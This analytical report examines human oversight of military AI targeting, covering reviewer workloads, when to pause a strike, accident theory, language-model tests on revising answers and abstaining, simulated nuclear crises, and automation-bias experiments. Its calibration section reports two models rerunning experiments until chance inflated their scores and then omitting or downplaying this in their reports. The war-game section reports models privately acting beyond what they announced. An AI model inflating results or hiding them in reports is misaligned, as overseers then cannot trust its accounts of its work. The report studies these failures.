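Twenty reviewers working for 24 hours without a break have 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and two reviewers have 2.9 minutes. With eight-hour shifts, an armed force would need three times as many people in either case to spend the same time on each target.

How much the difference matters depends on how quickly reviewers find errors. Suppose a reviewer has about a 7.7% chance of spotting a visible error in each minute of looking. The reviewer would then catch 90% of visible errors when given 28.8 minutes, but 21% when given 2.9 minutes.

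The two reviewers could stop more errors by checking only the 100 riskiest targets, which would again give them 28.8 minutes for each. If those 100 contained half of the errors, the reviewers would stop 4.5 of the ten, compared with about two if they checked every target. American target vetting, which commanders request only for riskier targets, works roughly like this. But somebody has to know which targets are risky. If staff draw up the shortlist from the system's own confidence scores, it will miss the errors the system makes with high confidence.

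US forces struck 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Reviewing each target for half an hour would have taken 1,000 hours, or ten to eleven people on duty at all times. That is a small number for a large military, so a shortage of staff is a weak excuse for rushing the review of planned strikes. Extra staff help much less when a target appears suddenly and may be gone in minutes.

### When a pause pays

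Waiting is also risky, because the target may move or the enemy may use it in the meantime. Suppose there is a 99.5% chance that a target is military, a correct strike is worth 1, and a wrong strike is worth −100. The expected value of striking now is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 100, or 0.495.

Now suppose that a perfect check is available but the delay reduces the value of the strike by 10%. Waiting for the check yields 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.896, nearly twice the expected value of striking immediately. Waiting remains the better choice unless the delay reduces the strike's value by more than about half. So a commander who is 99.5% sure, and who thinks a wrong strike is 100 times as bad as a correct one is good, should usually wait.

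Real checks are imperfect, but they can still pay. If the check never rejects a valid target, it is worth making when

q × L × c > (1 − q) × d

where q is the probability that the target is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong strike, c is the catch rate, and d is the share of the strike's value lost to delay. The left side is the harm that the check averts on average, and the right side is the value that the delay destroys. When the delay costs 10%, any catch rate above 20% is enough. The hurried reviewers with 2.9 minutes per target would only just manage that.

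The result depends heavily on q, which is hard to know. For a commander who is 99.95% sure, a perfect check is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is less than about 5%. An overconfident system therefore makes checks look like a waste of time. The software in the hospital example classified the site as military with 100% confidence, so a commander who believed it would never think a check worth any delay.

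The value of L is a moral and political choice. Santoro's Modern War Institute essay proposes setting the balance of errors in advance, which in this model means agreeing on L before the fighting starts.

Delay may harm missions less than commanders fear. According to the research organization CNA (2018), the international force in Afghanistan changed its procedures from 2009 to reduce the risk to civilians, such as by using surveillance to establish what normal civilian activity looked like before a strike. CNA found that the changes reduced civilian casualties "with no apparent cost to mission effectiveness." But the force faced an enemy without an air force and could often watch a site for a long time, which might not be possible against a well-armed state.

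Commanders can also reduce the loss from delay by starting with a step they can reverse. If they keep a drone over the warehouse and an armed aircraft within range, they can still strike after the check. If this reduces the loss from 10% to 2%, the check is worth making at any catch rate above 4%.

### When waiting is the irrecoverable error

In missile defense, the same reasoning can favor firing at once. Suppose a warship detects an object that has a 99.5% chance of being an incoming missile and a 0.5% chance of being a friendly aircraft. Losing the ship and shooting down the aircraft each count as 100 units of harm. If an immediate shot always stops the missile, firing now has an expected harm of 0.5 units. If the crew waits for a perfect check, and the delay gives the missile a 5% chance of getting through, the expected harm is 0.995 × 0.05 × 100, or about 5 units. Waiting is better only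 if the delay gives the missile less than about a 0.5% chance of getting through.

Whether the crew should wait depends largely on how likely a missile was in the first place. On a peacetime patrol near a busy air route, there might be a 90% chance that the object is an aircraft. Firing then has an expected loss of 90, compared with at most 10 for waiting, so the crew should wait even if a real missile would certainly sink the ship. The July 2026 bill's exemption for missile defense is therefore much easier to justify for a ship under attack than for one on a routine patrol.

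Holding fire can be fatal. In 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile defense system failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains that the Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not prioritize it because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long. A person asked to approve each shot could not have corrected the fault during the attack.

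### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems the worst accidents come from several small failures that combine. His theory of "normal accidents" relies on two properties. A system is interactively complex if separate failures can affect each other in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time for anyone to step in. Perrow considered serious accidents inevitable in the long run in systems with both properties, even if they are rare. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), he asked whether some systems have so much potential for catastrophe that they should not exist.

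The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As CNAS describes it, a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps came on, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. They were present, alert and authorized to act, but they didn't understand what was happening inside the plant.

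Tight coupling reduces the time available for review, and complexity lowers the catch rate. An approval step can loosen the coupling because the system has to wait for a person to act. Scharre compares two imaginary drones that hunt for enemy radars, one of which needs approval for each shot. If both start to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the operator of the drone that needs approval can stop it after one bad strike, while the other may keep firing until it runs out of missiles. The person may therefore fail to prevent the first irrecoverable error but can still prevent later ones. Identical software also has identical flaws, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake together.

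### High-reliability organizations

Other researchers replied that some organizations run dangerous systems under great pressure with very few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on US aircraft carriers. Before each landing, separate teams set by hand the four engines that control the cables that stop the plane. If the setting is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for mistakes. Even the most junior sailor on deck can suspend flight operations and will not be punished for being wrong.

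Rochlin and colleagues estimated that wrong settings with serious consequences occurred about once in a million. In the example with 1,000 targets and a 90% catch rate, one target in 1,000 is wrongly struck, a thousand times that rate. So people can check each other's work extremely well.

But the carriers had advantages that a targeting team may lack. Leveson and colleagues point out that the researchers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather without major consequences. The junior sailor also has authority only to abort a landing, which is almost always safe over open sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly into the path of another plane.

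A reviewer who can only reject a planned strike on a warehouse is much like the sailor. An officer defending a ship against missiles is more like the airport pilot, because refusing to fire is also dangerous. Someone who approves a strike may also never find out what was in the building, whereas carrier crews quickly learn when a setting was wrong.

Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident. They argue that risk depends on the design of a particular system, and that designers can often change how tightly its parts are coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep planes far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Their view seems more useful for military AI. Calling a targeting system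 complex and tightly coupled gives its designers a reason to build in pauses, but doesn't prove that a disaster is inevitable.

### How far to trust fixed rates

The formulas are better for comparing safeguards than for predicting how many wrong strikes a campaign will produce. One reason is that p and c affect each other. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expect that if a system's top option is usually right, users will start to select it automatically, especially under time pressure. Suppose engineers cut the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and reviewers come to trust the system so much that their catch rate falls from 90% to 70%. The expected number of wrong strikes in 1,000 targets then rises from 1 to 1.5. In experiments, how often people follow bad machine advice varies a good deal with the task.

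Catch rates can also change over time. With 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets a day, each reviewer sees 50 targets a day and gets a wrong one about every other day. If the system's error rate were 0.1%, that would happen about once every 20 days, and skipping a step would nearly always seem harmless. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how organizations come to treat an unsafe practice as normal when it repeatedly causes no disaster. Reliability can also decline much faster. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), describes how the submarine USS *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after crew members did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. It says the culture on board went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours."

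Even the machine's error rate depends on what one counts. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of the Patriot system's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18% per engagement. But CNAS reports that 60 Patriot batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the error rate per observation tiny.

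The formula for the chance of at least one wrong strike also assumes that errors are independent, but errors from shared data tend to come in clusters. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an outdated database causes ten wrong strikes, and otherwise there are none. The expected number is still 1, as in the original example, but the chance of at least one is 10% instead of 63%. A reviewer who discovers the first wrong strike in a cluster can halt the rest. But at 1,000 decisions a day, a flaw that takes six hours to discover could affect 250 decisions first.

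Low error rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one strike in 1,000 is wrong, an armed force would need about 3,000 independent strikes with no errors, and would have to investigate each one thoroughly enough to know it was correct. It could measure the share of errors that reviewers catch sooner by planting known errors in their work, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to include. A calculated failure rate also covers only the failures somebody thought to include. Leveson and colleagues note that nuclear plants of the design that failed at Chernobyl have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

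## Tests of AI systems on incomplete and changing evidence

To reassess a situation, a language model has to propose explanations, but also revise its answer when the facts change, indicate when they are not enough to answer the question, request missing information, and estimate how reliable its conclusion is. Researchers have tested each of these skills, though mostly with puzzles, medical cases and games, and often on models that newer ones have since replaced.

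### Revising an answer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, asked ten language models to choose one of three candidates by a simple rule. A candidate with priority won automatically, and if nobody had priority, the highest score won. The researchers told each model that B had priority, and the model chose B. They then withdrew B's priority and asked again. B was still the right choice in half of the cases, because it also had the highest score, while in the other half another candidate did and the right answer changed.

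Every model chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same, compared with 33% for guessing. The 93.1% is weaker evidence of reassessment than it looks, because a model that rules out B and compares only the other two candidates gets all of those cases right. Some of the models' written explanations show this mistake.

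A similar mistake could matter in targeting. Suppose a system has labeled a building a hospital because an aid agency listed it as one and ambulances keep arriving. The agency then withdraws the listing because its paperwork has expired. A system with this fault might remove the hospital label even though ambulances are still arriving.

Park and colleagues repeated the test on three established sets of reasoning problems. In the table, the figures in brackets are for models that wrote a brief reason before answering.

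| Task | Right before the withdrawal | Right when the answer should stay | Right when the answer should change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% (74.5%) | 93.1% (91.8%) |
| Tracking a situation over time (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% (79.8%) | 56.4% (80.1%) |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% (53.5%) | 81.3% (80.9%) |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% (41.2%) | 42.3% (58.4%) |

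Writing a brief reason helped the models a good deal, but telling them to look over the remaining evidence did not. In five of the models, that instruction raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate. Extra training on one kind of problem helped a lot with that kind and much less with others.

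The ten models were versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo with at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers did not let any of them reason at length. The results probably apply more to software that has to run on a vehicle's own computer than to the strongest models in a data center.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested models on tasks they had done well on, but with the instructions split into pieces and at most one piece revealed per turn. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, and models that went wrong early in the conversation did not recover.

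*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the earlier study's explanation and attributes the drop in performance to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean. The simulated users in the earlier study were passive and never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Software that rewrote the users' messages recovered much of the lost performance. If this explanation is right, an analyst who receives a new report should probably start a new conversation with all the facts in one message instead of adding to a long one. But rewriting cannot supply a fact that nobody has provided, and the passive simulated users are a fair approximation of a reviewer who has three minutes per target.

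### Admitting that a question has no answer

A photograph of a building may not show what the building is for, and an AI system asked about its purpose should then say so. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when a question rests on a false assumption, has no agreed answer or comes with too little evidence. The best models of mid-2025 had trouble with most of the datasets, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Additional training in reasoning made models more accurate on questions that had answers, but worse at declining to answer the others. A carefully written standing instruction helped, though the researchers doubt that instructions alone can make abstention reliable.

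On one dataset, made up of math problems with missing information, models that were more accurate in general were also better at abstaining. But they were worse at abstaining on another dataset, whose questions they could not answer because their training data ended too early. The second result is more worrying for the warehouse that now stores food, since a system's knowledge of the building was correct when its training data ended.

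*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) partly explains why models answer unanswerable questions. It studied reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their working often contained signs that a question had no answer, but they answered it anyway. The researchers measured how likely a model was to write "I don't know" at various points in its working, and found that its confidence in that response was often too low for it to abstain. They built a monitor that detects signs that a question is unanswerable and steers the model toward abstaining.

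A targeting reviewer who sees only "barracks, 95%" would miss any such signs. Software could pass them on with very little effort, by showing the model's reasoning or flagging the case automatically. Both abstention studies are more than a year old, so we can't tell from them how often the models of December 2026 make the same mistake.

### Asking for missing information

Medicine provides the strongest evidence against the first premise. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians who could consult reference materials were right in 36% of cases, and those who could not were right in 22%.

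*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a physician or AI system must find most of the facts for itself. It begins with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near a tonsil, whom antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The physician or system can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. A language model acting as gatekeeper holds the full case file but reveals a fact only in reply to a specific request, and it refuses to interpret results. Each medical test adds to a bill, which discourages ordering all of them.

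In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after every finding. The second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third challenges the leading diagnosis by looking for evidence that contradicts it and proposing tests that could prove it wrong. The fourth controls costs, and the fifth checks for errors. This process closely resembles the "orient" step, which Johnson thinks machines handle worst.

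Most of the diagnostic skill seems to come from the underlying model. In the 2025 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of cases without the five roles, at $7,850 per case, and in 79.9% with them, at $2,397. The older GPT-4o was right in 49.3% on its own. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, also notes that much of the gain in the newer study came from stronger models. The best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

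MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians is less impressive than it looks, because they were generalists working alone, and specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. But this does little to support the first premise. If machines could not reassess, MAI-DxO should have done badly regardless of how the physicians did.

Memorization is a more serious worry. The journal published the cases between 2017 and 2025, so a model may have read them in training. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases to check for this, but newer models may well have seen those too. The system's 80% score on a separate set of emergency department cases, where physicians scored 47%, eases this worry somewhat. Both sets were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not establish what would happen to real patients.

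At first, the gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when somebody asked for a test that was not in the case file. This gave away which lines of inquiry were dead ends, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. The change made the evaluation fairer, but it also meant that every reasonable request got an answer. MAI-DxO has shown that it can choose good questions. The evaluation provides little evidence of what the system does when a question goes unanswered, which matters a great deal for military use because the only drone may be elsewhere.

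Current models do much worse on open-ended office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts.

An earlier round of the same tests produced a clear failure to reassess. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had all the information it needed to find the real cause, and nobody was trying to deceive it. But it didn't consider that its own instrument might be at fault, which is also a common way to misread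 a sensor.

The medical and office results are compatible. In the diagnosis test, the system is given the goal of finding a disease and a set list of possible actions, and one of its five roles is assigned to challenge the leading answer. No one was assigned to do this for Astra. Hong and colleagues found more generally that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that called for judgment. A well-designed procedure may therefore lead a model to reassess its answer when it would not do so unprompted. Instructions had only a weak effect in the retraction tests, which suggests that adding one line to a prompt is not enough.

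### Calibration

A system that is wrong in 17% of hard cases could still be very useful if its confidence showed which cases those were. Suppose it handles 1,000 such cases and sends the 200 it is least sure of to a person. Those 200 would include all 170 errors if its confidence were a perfect guide to them, but only about 34 if its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right. Its accuracy would be 83% either way, so a commander can't work out from accuracy alone how much human review to plan for.

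Few studies have directly measured calibration under changing evidence, but there is some evidence on whether a model's account of its own success can be trusted. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train AI models. Sol's best method achieved 15% of the gains of a technique published by human researchers, and Fable 5's achieved none.

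Both models then reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. In the transcripts, both models had noted that this would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs only in the hope of a luckier result. Its final report gave the repeated runs a brief mention, while Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye do not know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

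This was a research task with a score to maximize, so it may exaggerate how often a model would mislead an intelligence analyst. But an analyst could still be misled in the same way if an agent checked a site against several databases and reported only the one that matched. The summary would look like independent confirmation. A record of every query, written by the surrounding software rather than the model, would be a better basis for approval than the model's summary.

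In the same study, a later model, Fable 5.1, made the opposite error. It had probably learned the published technique from its training data and tried to implement it, but after several experiments went badly, it gave up on a method that was known to work. Reassessing can make a decision worse, as it would if a targeting system abandoned a correct identification after one poor photograph.

### Simulated nuclear crises

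In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary states and found that several tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. They also failed to distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponent. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

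For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more demanding test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move and stated its confidence in the forecast. It then announced an action and privately chose the one it would take, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

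The most striking figure in the study is that 95% of games saw "tactical nuclear use." This does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions. It means that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one side at some point took an action scored at 450 or more on a ladder that runs up to 1,000. The exception was a 40-turn game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. The rungs above 450 include a strategic nuclear threat at 850 and a final warning at 950, neither of which involves firing anything, and Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use." So the share of games in which a weapon went off may be somewhat lower. (Confusingly, 95% is also the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.)

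Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a simulated accident raised it to full strategic nuclear war. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

The forecasts are more informative about the first premise than the body count is. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. For comparison, major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear posturing scores 175. The models often predicted each other's moves quite well, but when they underestimated an opponent, they were off by 135 to 179 points on average. These figures measure accuracy. Testing calibration would require comparing the models' stated confidence with how often their forecasts came true.

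Deadlines made GPT-5.2's earlier behavior a poor guide to what it would do next. It was so restrained in open-ended games that it lost every one it played against the other two models. When a scenario had a fixed end and GPT-5.2 faced defeat, it escalated sharply, and it won 75% of those games. Its opponents kept predicting restraint because it had been restrained so far. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the second-to-last turn and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking." GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

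Gemini came closer to identifying the danger. It wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strategic strike, but then forecast only a threat. The forecast was wrong, and the game ended in nuclear war. As in the failure on unanswerable questions, the model had written down the correct explanation, but it did not affect the answer enough.

Several features of the games limit what they can show about real crises:

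- No people played, so the games can't tell us whether human leaders would have forecast any better.
- The instructions gave the leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable," and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Some of the aggression may be obedient role-play.
- The simulation deliberately let older events fade from the models' memory, although it preserved major betrayals.
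- The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Payne also stresses that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The results are more relevant to a model that advises a leader or summarizes the other side's intentions. After an opponent has bluffed five times, a model that mentions a possible real attack only in its reasoning could give very bad advice the sixth time.

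### From hospitals and games to combat

The gatekeeper in the medical test is honest. Real patients may forget things or lie, but an enemy can also study a military's AI system and disguise its actions to mislead that system. Payne's games included deception, and the models handled it poorly. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Its opponents had this record in memory and still failed to adjust. A human enemy could exploit the same weakness by behaving predictably for weeks before an attack.

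Feedback is also scarcer in war. Researchers can grade answers to the journal's cases because every case has an established diagnosis. If nobody finds out what a bombed building was, nobody can use the case to train a model, measure its calibration or notice that it has begun to fail. Running more simulated games does not solve this problem, because the designer of a game decides what is true in it. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

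A model may also find it harder to list the possible explanations for military evidence than for a patient's symptoms. Even a rare disease is usually described in the medical literature the model was trained on, while a building's new use may not be recorded in any document.

These differences matter more for some military decisions than for others. Planning a strike on the food warehouse days ahead resembles a diagnosis, because nobody is lying, there is a correct answer, and staff can order the equivalent of medical tests, such as a new photograph or a call to an aid agency. A system like MAI-DxO, with one role assigned to prove that the site is not a depot, could plausibly catch the error. The medical results are a much poorer guide to decisions about a target that appears suddenly or an enemy who is staging what the sensors see.

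Human officers suffer from deception and missing feedback as well, so these conditions do not show that people would do better.

### What remains of the first premise

MAI-DxO, a medical diagnosis system, starts with almost no information, chooses what to find out, revises its list of possible diagnoses and usually reaches the right one. It is a counterexample to the claim that current machines cannot reassess an uncertain situation, though the claim still holds for a fixed classifier with a closed list of labels.

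The defensible claim about general models is that they reassess evidence well in some settings and fail in others, and that it is hard to predict which. Some failures are elementary, such as Astra's misreading of its own experiment. Before giving such a model the final decision on a strike, a military would need evidence from the setting in which it would use the model, and an 83% score in medicine is no substitute. A government that wants to keep a person in the loop should not base its case on the assumption that machines have a permanent limit, since accuracy on the diagnosis test rose by 29 percentage points between GPT-4o and o3.

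An armed force could test the premise much more directly with old target folders on sites whose true use it later established, including some that had changed from military to civilian use. In some folders, the decisive fact would be available if the system requested it. In others, a report would contradict an earlier one, a source would withdraw its claim, or the evidence would be insufficient. The testers would count how often the system requested information, revised its answer or declined to answer, and record the confidence it assigned to its wrong answers. Giving the same folders to experienced officers, with the same time limits, would test the second premise too.

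## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

The existing experiments on people are simpler than a test on old target folders. In most of them, a person judges a case, receives a machine's advice and gives a final answer. Researchers then check whether the person accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice.

Automation bias takes two forms. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a food warehouse because the software labels it a military depot. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

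For a planned strike, automation bias is usually the more dangerous fault, whereas in missile defense algorithm aversion can be just as deadly.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians. Lauren Kahn, one of the three researchers, has called the human in the loop a myth. The researchers invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in May 2025 and offered them a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians had done the same task in 2022 as part of a larger survey in nine countries. To make the groups comparable, the researchers kept only civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

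Participants had to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five practice rounds, in which they had no time limit and learned whether they were right. Ten real rounds followed, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some features were partly or fully hidden.

After most of their answers, participants received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst." They read that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, or that it was still being tested and trained. The software chose at random whether the recommendation was right. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer and could then keep or change it.

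The researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds, because a hidden feature in the harder ones made it impossible to check the advice by eye. They counted switching to wrong AI advice as automation bias, and not switching to correct AI advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
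| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how easily bad advice swayed people, because the 516 rounds in the table seem to include rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could commit this error. If 236 cadets each play five easier rounds and get AI advice, whether right or wrong, in 44% of them, the total is about 519. The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups such as age and sex. It used only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, so the rates roughly double.

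Cadets did not catch all of the other 91.7% of the machine's errors. Some had already made the same error, and the researchers counted anyone who stuck to a wrong answer as having rejected the wrong advice. If cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in the practice rounds, about 23% would have agreed with wrong advice from the start and another 8% would have switched to it, so cadets would have caught about 69% of the errors. The same calculation for civilians gives 34%. These figures are rough because the real rounds were timed and the practice rounds were not, but they show that a reviewer's own skill at the task can matter more than resistance to bad advice.

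The figures for aversion have a similar problem. About half of the 516 rounds must have had correct advice, so cadets left their answer unchanged in nearly nine out of ten of those. Many of the cadets were presumably right already, so had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. The data do not really support their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, nor do they show that cadets and civilians were equally averse.

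The difference in automation bias is better supported, although it rests on only 20 errors by cadets. Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training, which includes AI, may explain it, but say they cannot prove this. There are other possible reasons. Civilians scored 52% in practice on a question with two possible answers, so many were probably guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. The civilians also came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, before chatbots were common. The researchers argue that the three-year gap matters little because the airplane task had not changed.

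The participants were also students taking a survey, and no lives depended on their answers. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete it. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice could not revise their answers.

The task's main weakness as evidence on the second premise is that it had only two possible answers. It tested whether people could defend a correct identification against bad advice, but not whether they could think of an answer that wasn't listed, such as a hospital when the form listed only barracks and depot. People may be good at this, but experiments with a fixed list of answers can't show it.

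### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, report the full survey of 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about exposure to AI and experience using it.

People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check.

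This curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it appears, because it includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right. The people at the peak were more responsive to advice but not necessarily misled more often. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions completely correctly.

A separate analysis gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often participants who had done badly during practice corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, when they changed an answer. The share of corrections rose from about 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with a lot. But in the West Point comparison, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. That model tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a curved one.

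The survey also bears on the third premise, that the person in the loop has enough time and information. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they could see less of the airplane. Skill had a larger effect. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Relying more on the machine when you have less information or skill is reasonable if the machine is good, but it is dangerous if others are counting on you to check the machine independently.

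### Soldiers who distrust or ignore the machine

Two experiments on Israeli military personnel came closer to real targeting. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

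*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, which Shereshevsky complains legal scholars often assume without evidence. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

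The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a computer. But it compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and soldiers could trust both too much. A test of whether these participants would have stopped a strike on the food warehouse would need to include wrong targets and count how many they reject. The extra detail needs the same test, because it made people more willing to act on the software's recommendations, which is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

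Machine advice made no detectable difference in an Australian experiment. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached with an object such as a rifle or a camera. The cadets could click to shoot, but their orders required them to positively identify hostile intent first. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

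Neither correct nor incorrect labels measurably changed the cadets' decisions, though with 81 participants the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the software. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the cadets being able to see the rifle or the camera for themselves. A reviewer who receives a target folder usually has no independent view of the building, so the result is reassuring about a soldier watching live video but is much weaker evidence about a person approving a list.

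### Do people and machines make better decisions together?

Military experiments are still few, but researchers have run hundreds in other fields, such as medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a human in the loop would.

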